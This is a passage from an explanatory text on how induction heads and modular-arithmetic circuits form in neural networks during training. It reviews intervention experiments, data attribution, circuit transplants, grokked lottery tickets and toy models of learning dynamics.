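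The task is also unusually hard for a lazy network, because the symbols contain no information about the numbers they stand for. In Kumar's quadratic task, networks whose initial features suited the function generalized almost immediately. Wentworth's account might therefore apply better to tasks for which random features are already useful.

He also made his claim about very large networks, and under common settings the linear approximation improves as networks get wider. But *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that infinitely wide networks that stay lazy do not grok modular tasks. A wide enough network might satisfy his premise and so never learn the trigonometric circuit from a small share of the table.

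The long delay depends on the training settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and text and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Lyu and colleagues attribute the grokking on images and text to large starting weights and small weight decay. Networks trained in the usual way may have a much shorter lazy period, or no noticeable one.

Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on repeated sequences of random tokens. When it got new sequences at every step, its training and test losses dropped sharply together as induction heads formed. With only 512 sequences to learn from, it memorized them first and generalized later. Language models train mostly on text they haven't seen before, which is closer to the first case, so their induction heads probably form without a long memorization period.

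## Experiments that intervene while a circuit is forming

Checkpoints show the order in which the parts of a circuit appear, but they can't show that one part caused the next, because both might depend on something else that changed in the same stretch of training. Disabling a head in a finished model gives causal evidence only about that model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that such an ablation shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. To show that a capability developed because the head formed, researchers have to intervene in its formation.

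Researchers have intervened in circuit formation by building part of the circuit into the network, switching off heads from the first step of training, removing or repeating training examples, and moving a finished circuit or mask into an untrained network. If supplying a part makes the circuit form sooner, its absence was causing some of the delay. If another head takes over when the usual one is off, the usual head's starting weights weren't essential.

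### Building in the previous-token step

Olsson and colleagues changed how attention heads compute their keys. Normally the key at position j depends only on the vector at position j. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends every key with the one before it:

k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here α is a single trainable number for each head, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is 0.1, the new key at position j is 90% the key of the previous token. In a text of the form A B ... A, a query for A will then match at the position of B, so a single head can find and copy B, which would otherwise take two heads.

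If the lack of a previous-token step holds induction back, smeared keys should let one-layer models develop in-context learning and two-layer models develop it sooner. Olsson and colleagues found both effects when they trained smeared-key models in exactly the same way as their ordinary small models. They plot the earlier onset in two-layer models but don't quantify it.

The result is hard to reconcile with the two-layer circuit being complete at initialization, because supplying a part that the network already had should have made little difference. It is weaker evidence on whether some heads start with an advantage, since even a favoured induction head could not work until the previous-token head had formed. Smeared keys might also help with other computations that involve neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions about large models from the experiment.

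### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more flexible method called clamping. It holds chosen activations (values that the network computes as it processes an input) at chosen levels throughout training, while gradient descent trains everything else. The idea came from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of particular neurons.

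They trained a transformer with two attention layers and eight heads per layer on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A". The letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for their labels, so the correct next label here is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorizing which label belongs to which character doesn't help. The model has to find the earlier A and copy the label after it, which is what an induction circuit does.

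With 50 characters and five labels, the model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. It stayed there for a while, then improved abruptly to 99.99%. It also worked on characters and pairs of labels that were not in its training data.

To find out what caused the sudden improvement, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the second-layer heads and supplied different parts of the circuit in perfect form:

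| What they supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a sudden drop |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's complete job | Matching and copying | A plateau, then a drop that took a little over a third as long |
| Perfect copying | The first layer's job and matching | A short plateau, then a quick drop |
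| The first layer's job and perfect copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| A perfect attention pattern in the induction head | Copying | A smooth decline from the start |

The plateau therefore comes from parts that depend on one another. Singh and colleagues identify three: the first layer passes on the identity of the previous token, the induction head matches its query to the right key, and the same head copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

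The effects of changing the data support this division. Adding more characters to tell apart slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed the learning of copying but not of matching. Either change delayed the sudden improvement in the full network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* instead attributes the sharp transition in this study to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. That can't be the main cause, because the network with a single second-layer head also had a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

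Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern in each one, and measured the loss. The resulting curve, which is meant to track copying, still dropped suddenly. When they supplied the same pattern throughout training, copying improved smoothly. A part's curve across checkpoints can therefore look abrupt even if the part is easy to learn by itself, because each checkpoint records how far the part has developed alongside the others.

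No part of the circuit was ready-made, since the network had to learn to match and to copy even when everything else worked perfectly. But the starting weights affected the circuit's form. Singh and colleagues found this when they trained networks from three seeds, copied the finished first layer from each, and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new second layer always started with the weights of one particular seed, and it learned much faster on the first layer from that seed.

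All three first layers had worked well in their own networks. But a first layer can record "preceded by A" in many equivalent ways, and each had apparently learned one that suited the random weights of its own second layer. The trained part of Dong and colleagues' model similarly adapted to its frozen query and key matrices.

### Training with only one or two induction heads

All eight second-layer heads in the full network ended up doing some induction, although head 3 formed first and was the strongest. The finished network still got 98% of the answers right when head 3 was the only second-layer head left on, and about 98% when only the other seven were on. Switching off any one of those seven made almost no difference.

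An ordinary ablation would therefore suggest that most of these heads do nothing. To test whether the network needed them to learn the task, Singh and colleagues trained it again from the same initialization with only one second-layer head active from the start. They repeated this for each of the eight heads, and every one learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. When they left head 3 and any one other head active, the loss curve came close to the full network's.

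Any one of the eight heads was enough for the network to learn when trained alone, and extra heads made learning faster. The heads have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, so the popular picture of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which large networks succeed because they are likely to contain a rare lucky subnetwork, describes this case poorly. The hypothesis doesn't say that the winning ticket is unique. None of the heads was a winning ticket by Frankle and Carbin's definition, because each took longer to learn than the full network.

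The starting weights made some heads learn faster than others. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, which may be why it came first in the full network. Singh and colleagues compare this to a race between heads to reduce the loss. Across 40 heads from five initializations, those that learned faster when trained alone tended to become stronger in the full network, which is some evidence for an initial advantage. This correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy when acting alone.

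How fast a head learned on its own didn't predict the rest of the order. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network but only the sixth fastest on its own. Perhaps later heads correct the mistakes of earlier ones, in which case the best complement to head 3 need not be the fastest learner. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. With perfect attention patterns, head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 were very good at those two. But the other heads mostly did worse than usual on the sequences that head 3 got wrong, which suggests that these sequences were simply harder.

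Some heads in small transformers are harder to replace. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer model on a task about ranking characters. The model formed an induction circuit, but removing a second-layer head that did little induction itself caused serious damage. Geerts and colleagues suggest that this head routed information the other heads needed. They removed it only after training, so another head might have learned its job if this one had been missing from the start.

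They also trained the same kind of model on linear regression problems, where each sequence gives examples of a linear function and the model predicts the next value. No induction circuit formed. The architecture makes the circuit possible, but it forms only when looking up and copying helps the model predict the training data.

### Sharing parts with a competing strategy

In the experiments above, only induction solved the task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a version in which the network could also memorize the labels, because each of 12,800 types of character kept the same label throughout training. The network could still look up the label instead, because every sequence contained a labelled example of the character in question.

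The model first learned to look up the label in the sequence. Later it used a hybrid strategy: it had memorized which label belonged to the character, but could copy that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. To test which strategy determined the answer, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the sequence. A model that looks up the answer then gives the swapped label, while a model that relies on memory gives the original one. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the model gradually shifted from lookup to memory.

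The second-layer heads changed very little during this transition, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by mixing weights from different checkpoints. Giving each checkpoint the second layer from the end of training hardly changed its behaviour, except at the earliest checkpoints. A model with the first layer from one checkpoint behaved as that checkpoint had, even when its second layer came from much later in training.

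So the same second-layer heads served both strategies, which helps explain why lookup developed at all, given that the model later abandoned it. Singh and colleagues found that lookup could not emerge quickly on its own in this set-up. It depended on the slower development of the hybrid strategy, which needs those heads to copy labels. "Coopetition" in the title refers to this mix of competition and cooperation between the two strategies.

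The two strategies shared parts of the network, and progress on one helped to build the other, which complicates the picture of circuits as separate subnetworks competing for control. The outcome also depended on the data. When Singh and colleagues used the same image of a character in both places, rather than two different drawings of it, the model kept looking up the answers instead of switching to the hybrid strategy.

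### Removing and repeating training examples

Such experiments are easier on small artificial tasks, but the results may not apply to natural text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened on the training data of four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, to find which pieces of text cause induction heads to form.

For each piece of text z, they estimated how training on it would change a particular head:

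influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on z, f measures how well the head performs induction, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to that head's weights. A training step on z moves those weights in the direction −∇L(z), and the formula estimates whether that raises f. H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects for the loss being more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues had to approximate H⁻¹ because calculating it exactly would take far too much computation.

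They calculated these scores for all the text in the part of training when induction heads form. Then they reran that part with the same settings and data order, but either left out the most influential texts or included them more than once. They changed at most 10% of the texts.

Removing influential texts delayed the induction heads or weakened their early growth, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect. The models' in-context learning strengthened or weakened along with the heads. The method gave similar results for previous-token heads.

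Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, program code and even meaningless strings of repeated characters. This makes sense because an induction head reduces the loss whenever a sequence occurs again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* supports this with its finding that induction heads form if pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat often enough and the first token of a pair predicts the second reliably enough.

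Chen and colleagues found no sign that a few especially useful texts trigger the formation of the heads. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly over training. Replacing them with influential texts from other periods gave similar results, while random replacements made a clear difference. The induction heads still developed somewhat when the model learned from only 5% of the texts.

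The induction heads also reached similar final scores whether the influential texts were missing or repeated, so the texts affected how quickly the heads formed more than how good they became. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads depend on the training data as a whole, because the heads slightly improve predictions on so many texts.

This fits the construction view well, since it identifies the data that the heads develop from. It doesn't rule out selection, because a useful text could also speed up the selection of an existing circuit. All runs for a given model used the same initial weights, so the experiment can't show how much those weights mattered.

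Chen and colleagues also used their results to make artificial training data. A language model extracted patterns from the influential texts and wrote code to generate more text like them. Data based on patterns from the smallest model made induction heads form sooner in models of every size they tested.

### Transplanting an induction circuit

One way to test the selection view is to compare a random network with one known to contain a useful circuit. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset*, using language models with 127 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

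They first trained a "donor" model on one type of data. Then they reset its token embeddings, output layer and tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens), but kept the trained weights of the layers in between, which they call the body. They then trained the model on English. The donor could no longer use anything it had learned about particular tokens, so any head start had to come from the body.

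The head start, measured in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better), was large at first. After 10 million words of English, the best donors trained on English, German and Turkish had perplexities 45%, 35% and 37% lower than models with random bodies. The perplexity was 20% lower for a donor trained on sequences of word classes, such as "noun verb noun", and 11% lower for the best donor trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets.

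The English and word-class donors had formed induction heads before the reset, and the Shuffle-Dyck donor had not. Most of the advantage from the first two disappeared when the randomly initialized models formed their own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training.

Fittschen and colleagues then trained each body three times. The runs used different random embeddings, tokenizers and orders of the data. In each run they recorded which of the 144 heads became induction heads:

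| Starting body | Heads that did induction in at least one run | Heads that did induction in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 |
| Trained on Shuffle-Dyck | 19 | 0 |
| Trained on word classes | 5 | 4 |
| Trained on English | 4 | 3 |

The heads that recurred in all three runs were exactly the donor's original induction heads. So when a body already contains an induction circuit, training reuses it in the same place, even though every token has a new embedding. With the random body, new induction heads appeared in different places in each run, which is good evidence that it did not contain a circuit that training could use in the same way.

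Fittschen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the initialization does not determine where induction heads form. They kept the random body the same, but the embeddings, which are also part of the initialization, changed along with the tokenizer and the data order. A head's advantage could depend on how its weights fit with the embeddings. When Singh and colleagues kept all the starting weights of their small model and changed only the order of the data, the results hardly changed.

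To find out which parts of the English donor gave the head start, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of it into an otherwise random model. They also replaced the same parts of the donor with new random weights. The table shows how much of the donor's advantage each model had after 30 million words. The circuit heads in the table are two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

| Parts | Transplanted into a random model | Replaced in the donor |
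|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| Circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six random heads only | −12% | 97% |

The first layer and the circuit heads together account for most of the advantage, but neither has much effect without the other. The previous-token heads have to attend by position, whatever the tokens are, and to do this they rely on a constant signal that the first layer writes at every position. When Fittschen and colleagues removed this signal, the main previous-token head almost completely stopped attending to the previous token, but it worked normally when they replaced the first layer's varying output with its average. The circuit in this model therefore needs the first layer as well as the two heads in the usual description.

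A transplant might also carry over other useful knowledge about language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model. They used measurements from the donor as a guide but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the artificial induction heads put 74–81% of their attention on the right token, compared with less than 1% in a random model. After 30 million words of English, the model with the artificial circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the random model.

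So a ready-made induction circuit gives a model a considerable head start, and random initialization evidently doesn't provide such a circuit. The benefit is temporary, though. After 300 million words, the model with the English donor was only about 1% better than the randomly initialized model, which had built its own circuit by then. Donors trained on only a million words of natural language raised the later model's perplexity by 24–51% after 10 or 30 million words, compared with using no donor, and Fittschen and colleagues don't know why.

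### Masks from before and after grokking

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, transplanted a pruning mask instead of a circuit. They trained a network on 40% of the examples of addition modulo 67 until it grokked. Then they pruned 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained the network, as Frankle and Carbin had done.

The long delay nearly disappeared, with the pruned network getting unseen examples right almost as soon as its training examples. Minegishi and colleagues call such a subnetwork a grokked ticket. They found similar effects in a transformer and on several other tasks, including polynomial regression and other kinds of modular arithmetic.

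They also made masks at different points in the first training run. Masks from before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet generalized, led to networks that never fully generalized. The performance of these networks depended on how well the original network was doing when the mask was made. Masks from after epoch 25,000 led to perfect generalization with less delay.

Minegishi and colleagues tested two other explanations. Pruning reduces the overall size of the weights, and smaller starting weights can shorten the delay in grokking. But full networks with starting weights scaled down to the same overall size did not generalize faster, and neither did networks pruned to the same number of weights by other standard methods. So neither small weights nor sparsity can account for the result, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute to the structure of the mask.

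The delay between memorization and generalization also depended on the share of weights deleted. It was shortest at 70%, and at 90% the network couldn't generalize. Heavier pruning made the network slower to fit its training data. The mask therefore shortens the time between memorizing the examples and finding the rule, but doesn't speed up learning in general.

Like the masks from trained image networks, a late mask seems to contain some of what the network learned. Minegishi and colleagues found repeating patterns in the weights of grokked tickets, as one would expect if the mask preserves connections that suit the wave-based algorithm. They also found that the set of large weights changed rapidly as the network began to generalize.

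Another experiment applied edge-popup, which searches for a mask that removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, to a network that had only memorized its training data. The new mask alone made the network generalize. The memorizing network may already have contained part of the general circuit, which grows during the long plateau before generalization. But edge-popup can also find a working network among random weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the circuit existed before the search.

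The comparison between early and late masks shows that the mask matters. Both kinds of ticket began with the same initial weights, so those weights can't explain why only the late masks worked. The starting weights may still matter, though, because the controls for size and sparsity don't test them. Testing them would require keeping a late mask and giving the surviving weights new random values, as Frankle and Carbin did with their image networks. A grokked mask might work with any starting weights if its pattern of connections is enough to specify the waves, but it might need the original weights if their signs also matter.

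## How gradient descent can find a circuit whose parts are useless alone

Ordinary training reliably produces induction circuits, even though each of the circuit's two attention heads seems useless without the other and gradient descent makes only changes that lower the loss right away.

There are three main explanations, and more than one of them could be true:

- Stepping stones: Each part forms because it is useful for something else, and the parts combine later. Biologists explain the eye in a similar way. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful without a lens, and a lens can then evolve in front of it.
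- A random walk: The weights wander a little as training goes on. Eventually they stumble on a half-formed pair of heads that works slightly, and gradient descent completes it.
- Weak beginnings: The random network already contains faint versions of both heads, mixed in with many other partial circuits. Training strengthens the ones that lower the loss, and the rest fade. This explanation borrows from the lottery ticket hypothesis and is the closest to the selection view.

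### A task without stepping stones

In ordinary text, the parts of a circuit can have many uses before the circuit is complete. For example, a previous-token head helps with common three-word phrases, because the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and Wang studied, the heads that later became the previous-token and induction heads already helped predict simple word sequences before the circuit formed.

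Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a repeated-sequence task that removes this help. A typical sequence is 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5. The numbers are random, except that the run 8 3 1 9 occurs twice, and the model has to predict the second occurrence. Apart from the repeat, no number gives any information about its neighbours, so a previous-token head can't improve the predictions by itself, but the transformer still learned the task.

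To succeed at this task, the model must have combined information across layers, because a single head can't choose a position based on the token before it. So the previous-token step can form without an earlier use, although success doesn't prove that the model used the standard pair of heads.

A partial solution can still help on this task, though. The next number in a repeated run has always appeared before, so a head that copies earlier numbers indiscriminately is slightly useful.

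### A faint trace of the previous token

The weak-beginnings explanation depends on untrained heads spreading their attention roughly evenly over earlier tokens. Such a head already attends a little to the previous token, so it acts as a weak previous-token head.

In the earlier example, "Ada Byron wrote letters and Ada", we can assume for simplicity that a first-layer head reads only the positions before its own, and reads them all equally. At position 2, it copies only "Ada". At position 3, it copies an equal blend of "Ada" and "Byron". The share of "Ada" falls from a half there to a third at position 4 and a quarter at position 5. The trace of "Ada" is therefore strongest at position 2, where "Byron" is. If the second-layer head at position 6 gives even slightly more weight to positions with a stronger trace of "Ada", it will read "Byron" a little more than the other words.

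In a long text the trace is much weaker. The word at position 500 makes up only 1/500 of what the head copies into position 501. Because the trace is not zero, gradient descent can still strengthen it.

### How weak parts strengthen one another

A toy model shows how such a weak start can grow. It is an illustration invented for this explanation, and it simplifies a model that Singh and colleagues used to plan their clamping experiments. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, which might stand for previous-token attention, matching and copying. The circuit needs all three, so its overall strength is the product abc. The ideal strength is 1, and the loss is

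L = ½ (1 − abc)²

If training takes very small steps, the strength of the first part changes at the rate

da/dt = −∂L/∂a = (1 − abc) · bc

The equations for b and c are the same, with ac and ab in place of bc. The factor 1 − abc is the remaining error. The factor bc makes the push on each part depend on how strong the other two are. When all three are at 0.1, the push on each is about 0.01. When all three are exactly zero, there is no push and the circuit never forms.

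Suppose the parts all start at the same small value x₀. They then stay equal, and while they are small the error is close to 1, so each part grows at the rate x². This gives

x(t) ≈ x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

which shoots upwards as t approaches 1/x₀. Parts that start at 0.1 take off after about 10 units of time, and parts that start at 0.01 take about 100. The approximation fails once the parts are large, because the shrinking error slows them down. For a start of 0.1, the exact equation gives these values:

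| Time | Strength of each part | Strength of the circuit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

The loss falls by less than 2% in the first five units of time and by 99% in the last two. Someone who saw only the loss would think the circuit appeared suddenly around time 9, although all three parts had been growing together from the start. With a starting value of 0.01, the plateau is about ten times as long, but the circuit still takes about 2 units to go from 10% to 90% of full strength.

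The plateau exists because the parts depend on one another. If b and c stay fixed at 1, then da/dt = 1 − a, and a grows fastest at the beginning. If only c stays fixed at 1, a and b still depend on each other, but the plateau is short, lasting about 2.3 units of time when they start at 0.1 and 4.6 when they start at 0.01. The model that Singh and colleagues used, in which each part is a list of numbers, behaves the same way, and so did their transformer when they clamped parts of its circuit.

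They also proved that the point where every part is zero is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. With three parts, a small step of size ε in the best direction lowers the loss only in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² for two parts. More parts therefore mean a longer plateau. In the toy model, four parts that start at 0.01 would take about 5,000 units of time to start growing rapidly.

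This kind of growth may also explain why induction heads' scores jump even though the texts that help the heads form are spread evenly over training. Chen and colleagues, who found this pattern, suggest that the jump comes once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. The toy model also jumps under a constant task, but it does so because its growth speeds itself up, without any critical amount of training.

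Real starting weights also have random signs, so the product abc may be negative at first. If a starts at −0.05 while b and c start at 0.1, the circuit initially does slight harm. But bc is positive, so a rises past zero, and the circuit takes off after about 24 units. In this case the wrong sign only delays the circuit, which would have taken off after about 12 units if a had started at +0.05.

### The same growth in a small transformer

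The toy model assumes that a circuit's strength is a product. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the equations for a real but simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The model reads N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorize them.

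The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors, so it has 28,672 weights when D = 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, 19 numbers are enough to describe all these weights throughout training, however large the model is. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together doesn't change the task on average, and neither does rotating all the label vectors or all the position vectors. The average gradient therefore has no preferred direction, so the weights can follow only a few patterns.

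In their experiments, three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction circuit:

- α makes each label's position attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose position carries a matching item.
- γ makes the model output the label that it has retrieved.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the model again, allowing only these three numbers to change. The numbers and the loss followed nearly the same curves as before, and the circuit formed slightly sooner. The circuit therefore did not need changes in the other 16 numbers to form.

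In the theory, every weight starts at exactly zero. The toy model would never move from there, but the transformer does. If all of a head's attention scores are zero, the head attends evenly to everything, so even this blank model reads a blend of the earlier items and labels. The circuit then forms in a fixed order:

1. The correct label makes up 1/(2N) of the blend that the second head reads. Outputting the blend is therefore slightly better than outputting nothing, and γ begins to grow at once, at a rate of 1/N.
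2. The first head leaves a faint trace of each item at its label's position, as in the "Ada" example. Once γ has grown, the second head can lower the loss by favouring the position with the right trace. But the trace is weak, so β grows at a rate of only about 1/(2N²).
3. A stronger trace would now make the matching work better, so α grows too. Its rate is roughly β times the rate of β, which means that α can't start until β has.

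With eight pairs, γ starts to grow at a rate of 1/8, while β later starts to grow at about 1/128. Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until the circuit forms grows as N², so for long sequences, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples that time. Their simulations matched this result.

This combines two of the explanations. The output step is a stepping stone, because it is useful before either attention step works. The two attention steps have weak beginnings, because evenly spread attention already does a little of what they will do. Once one part forms, it becomes useful to strengthen the weak version of the next.

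The result about timing depends on many assumptions. Only the three numbers can change, and they start at exactly zero. Training follows the average gradient over all possible sequences, in infinitely small steps. The vectors for different items, labels and positions are all at right angles to one another, the question is always about the last pair, and no position can attend to itself. The model also stores each layer's output separately, whereas ordinary transformers add the outputs together. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer transformer from random weights and found the same circuit in its finished weights. That supports their description of the finished circuit, but not necessarily the order in which its parts form.

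In this model the previous-token step comes last, but in Pythia and the two-layer language model it came before the induction heads. This is probably because previous-token heads have other uses in natural text but none in this task. If so, gradient descent uses intermediate steps that are useful on their own when the data provide them, but it can form the circuit with very few.

### Testing the random-walk explanation

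Circuits can form without luck in these models, but luck may still matter in harder problems. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem that seems to require it. The input is n switches, each set to +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which ones matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three switches, and a guess with two right switches and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than chance.

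Many kinds of network learned to solve small versions of this problem. Most of their training curves looked like a lucky search, with a long period of no visible progress and then a rapid improvement. But the details don't fit a random search:

- In a million training runs, none succeeded near the beginning. In a random search, some runs would get lucky early.
- Runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time, even though they trained on different random examples. If those examples were pushing the weights around at random, the times should have varied much more.
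- Beyond a certain size, making the network wider didn't make it learn faster. If the neurons were all searching at random, adding more of them should have kept shortening the search.
- The chance that random weights are close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially as n grows. On small problems, training time grew much more slowly, as a power of n that depended on k.

From the start, the gradient contains a faint signal about which switches matter, so the network doesn't need luck. Suppose the right answer is the product of two of five switches. A neuron that has a weight of 1 on each switch and is active when most of them are at +1 can't compute this product alone. But if training rewards the neuron for agreeing with the answer, the formula in Barak's paper gives an average push of +0.19 on the weights of the two relevant switches and −0.06 on the other three.

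This signal shrinks quickly as n and k grow, so distinguishing it from noise takes many examples. Meanwhile the loss stays flat, but Barak and colleagues could still see progress in how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

They also analysed a network that closely resembles the toy model. Its output is the product of k parts, each connected to its own group of switches, so the gradient for each part depends on the product of the others. They proved that when k is at least 3 and the groups are large, the network's error rate stays at 49% or more for almost all of training, compared with 50% for guessing.

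Their proof for more ordinary networks requires special starting weights and very large batches of examples, and the experiments covered only fairly small problems. The problem is also quite different from induction. But the main reason to believe in a random walk was that nothing else seemed to explain a flat loss, and these results show that continuous progress can explain it too. Nanda and colleagues compare their modular addition network to Barak's results because it also made continuous progress while its test performance looked flat.

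Lucky starting weights matter more when data is scarce. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same switch problem with a limited set of examples and found that wider networks could succeed with fewer. They attribute this to neurons they call winning lottery tickets, whose starting weights happen to let the network learn the relevant switches from less data.

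Suppose each neuron starts out connected to only s switches, where s is less than k. The chance that all s are relevant is roughly (k/n)^s, so the network needs about (n/k)^s neurons to contain one connected only to relevant switches. In Edelman's theorem, raising s by one multiplies the required width by about n/k and divides the required number of examples by about the same factor.

This is a clear case of a large network benefiting from a wider choice of random neurons. But the lucky neurons still have to learn the solution, though from fewer examples, so they are closer to winning tickets than to strong tickets.

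### Latent circuit or raw material

In the toy model and the small transformer, a circuit grows from a tiny overlap between what the untrained network does and what the finished circuit will do. Supporters of the selection view can reasonably call this overlap a latent circuit, because it exists before training and training amplifies it. In the toy model, the size of the overlap determines how long the circuit takes to appear.

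Supporters of the construction view can reasonably call what the random network contains raw material. If each of three parts starts at 0.01 of its final strength, the circuit starts at a millionth of its own, because the strengths multiply. A random network probably overlaps just as much with a vast number of useless circuits, so, as with strong tickets, the training data must explain why the induction circuit grows instead. And when the starting product is negative, the circuit does harm until training makes it useful.

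"Raw material" seems to describe Muşat's model better. All its weights start at zero, so there was no random initialization in which to find a lucky ticket. The overlap comes from the design of attention, so every transformer of this kind has it. This supports the idea that circuits have weak beginnings, but here those beginnings don't depend on chance.

When only one circuit can solve the task, the two views may predict the same measurements and differ only on whether a millionth of a circuit counts as a circuit. Their predictions differ when several circuits could solve it, because small random differences in how much each circuit overlaps with the initial network might then determine which one starts growing rapidly first.

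## Whether the starting weights decide which circuit wins

Modular addition suits this question because many circuits can solve it equally well. Each network that Nanda and colleagues trained used only a few of the 56 possible frequencies, and which ones it used varied with the random seed. If small differences in the starting weights decide which frequencies grow, researchers should be able to predict the outcome from those weights and change it by editing those weights.

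### A rough circle in the random embeddings

Nanda's favourite evidence for a latent circuit was an animation by Eric Michaud, a researcher at MIT. After training, the vectors that represent the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a circle when plotted along two suitable axes. Michaud plotted the random starting vectors along the same axes, and Nanda described the result as "pretty circle-y".

Michaud chose the axes afterwards, so it is hard to know how surprising this is. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that circles can be found even in random vectors. Suppose each number has a vector with d entries. Choosing an axis means choosing d coefficients, and a perfect circle requires p equations to hold along each axis. If d is at least p, these equations have a solution, so for any frequency, some pair of axes shows the random vectors as a perfect circle.

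Michaud took the axes from the trained network, though, rather than searching the random one for circles. Plotting the starting vectors from a different seed along the same axes would be a useful control. If those showed no circle, the final axes must partly reflect this network's own starting weights, which would suggest that training amplified a pattern the network began with.

Even that wouldn't show that the winning frequency had an advantage. If the vectors are random, with d = 128 entries and p = 113, each frequency has a direction along which its cosine wave is strongest, where it makes up about d/(d + p − 1) = 128/240, or 53%, of the variation. Along a direction chosen without looking at the vectors, it would make up less than 1%. So all 56 frequencies start with a rough circle somewhere, including those that later die out. The most important control is therefore to compare the frequencies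 that survive with those that don't.

Nanda also conceded that it is hard to distinguish a winning ticket at initialization from one "stumbled upon within the first 200 steps". Either would grow in the same way from then on. To tell them apart, researchers have to predict the winner from the weights at step 0, or change those weights and see whether a different frequency wins.

### Which frequencies survive

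Ding and colleagues did both. Their network has a trainable embedding table, which feeds two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and they trained it with strong weight decay. They measured how strongly the embeddings vary at frequency k by adding up the vectors E₀, E₁, ... for all the numbers, each multiplied by a wave:

F_k = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) Eₙ

The signal of frequency k is the squared length of F_k. In a random embedding, all frequencies have similar signals. By the end of training, usually only three to five frequencies have a large signal, and the signals of the rest have fallen almost to zero.

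Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new random values for the other weights and a new choice of training examples each time. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. But the same embedding didn't always produce the same survivors, so the rest of the starting weights or the choice of examples must matter as well.

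They then edited the embedding before training, strengthening or weakening one frequency. That frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal started far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when it started far below. This is much better evidence than the animation because only the starting signal changed. It shows that the starting weights can give a frequency an advantage.

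A frequency can also become part of the final circuit with practically no head start in the embedding. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost no signal at the others. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies instead of the weaker one. They do not explain why.

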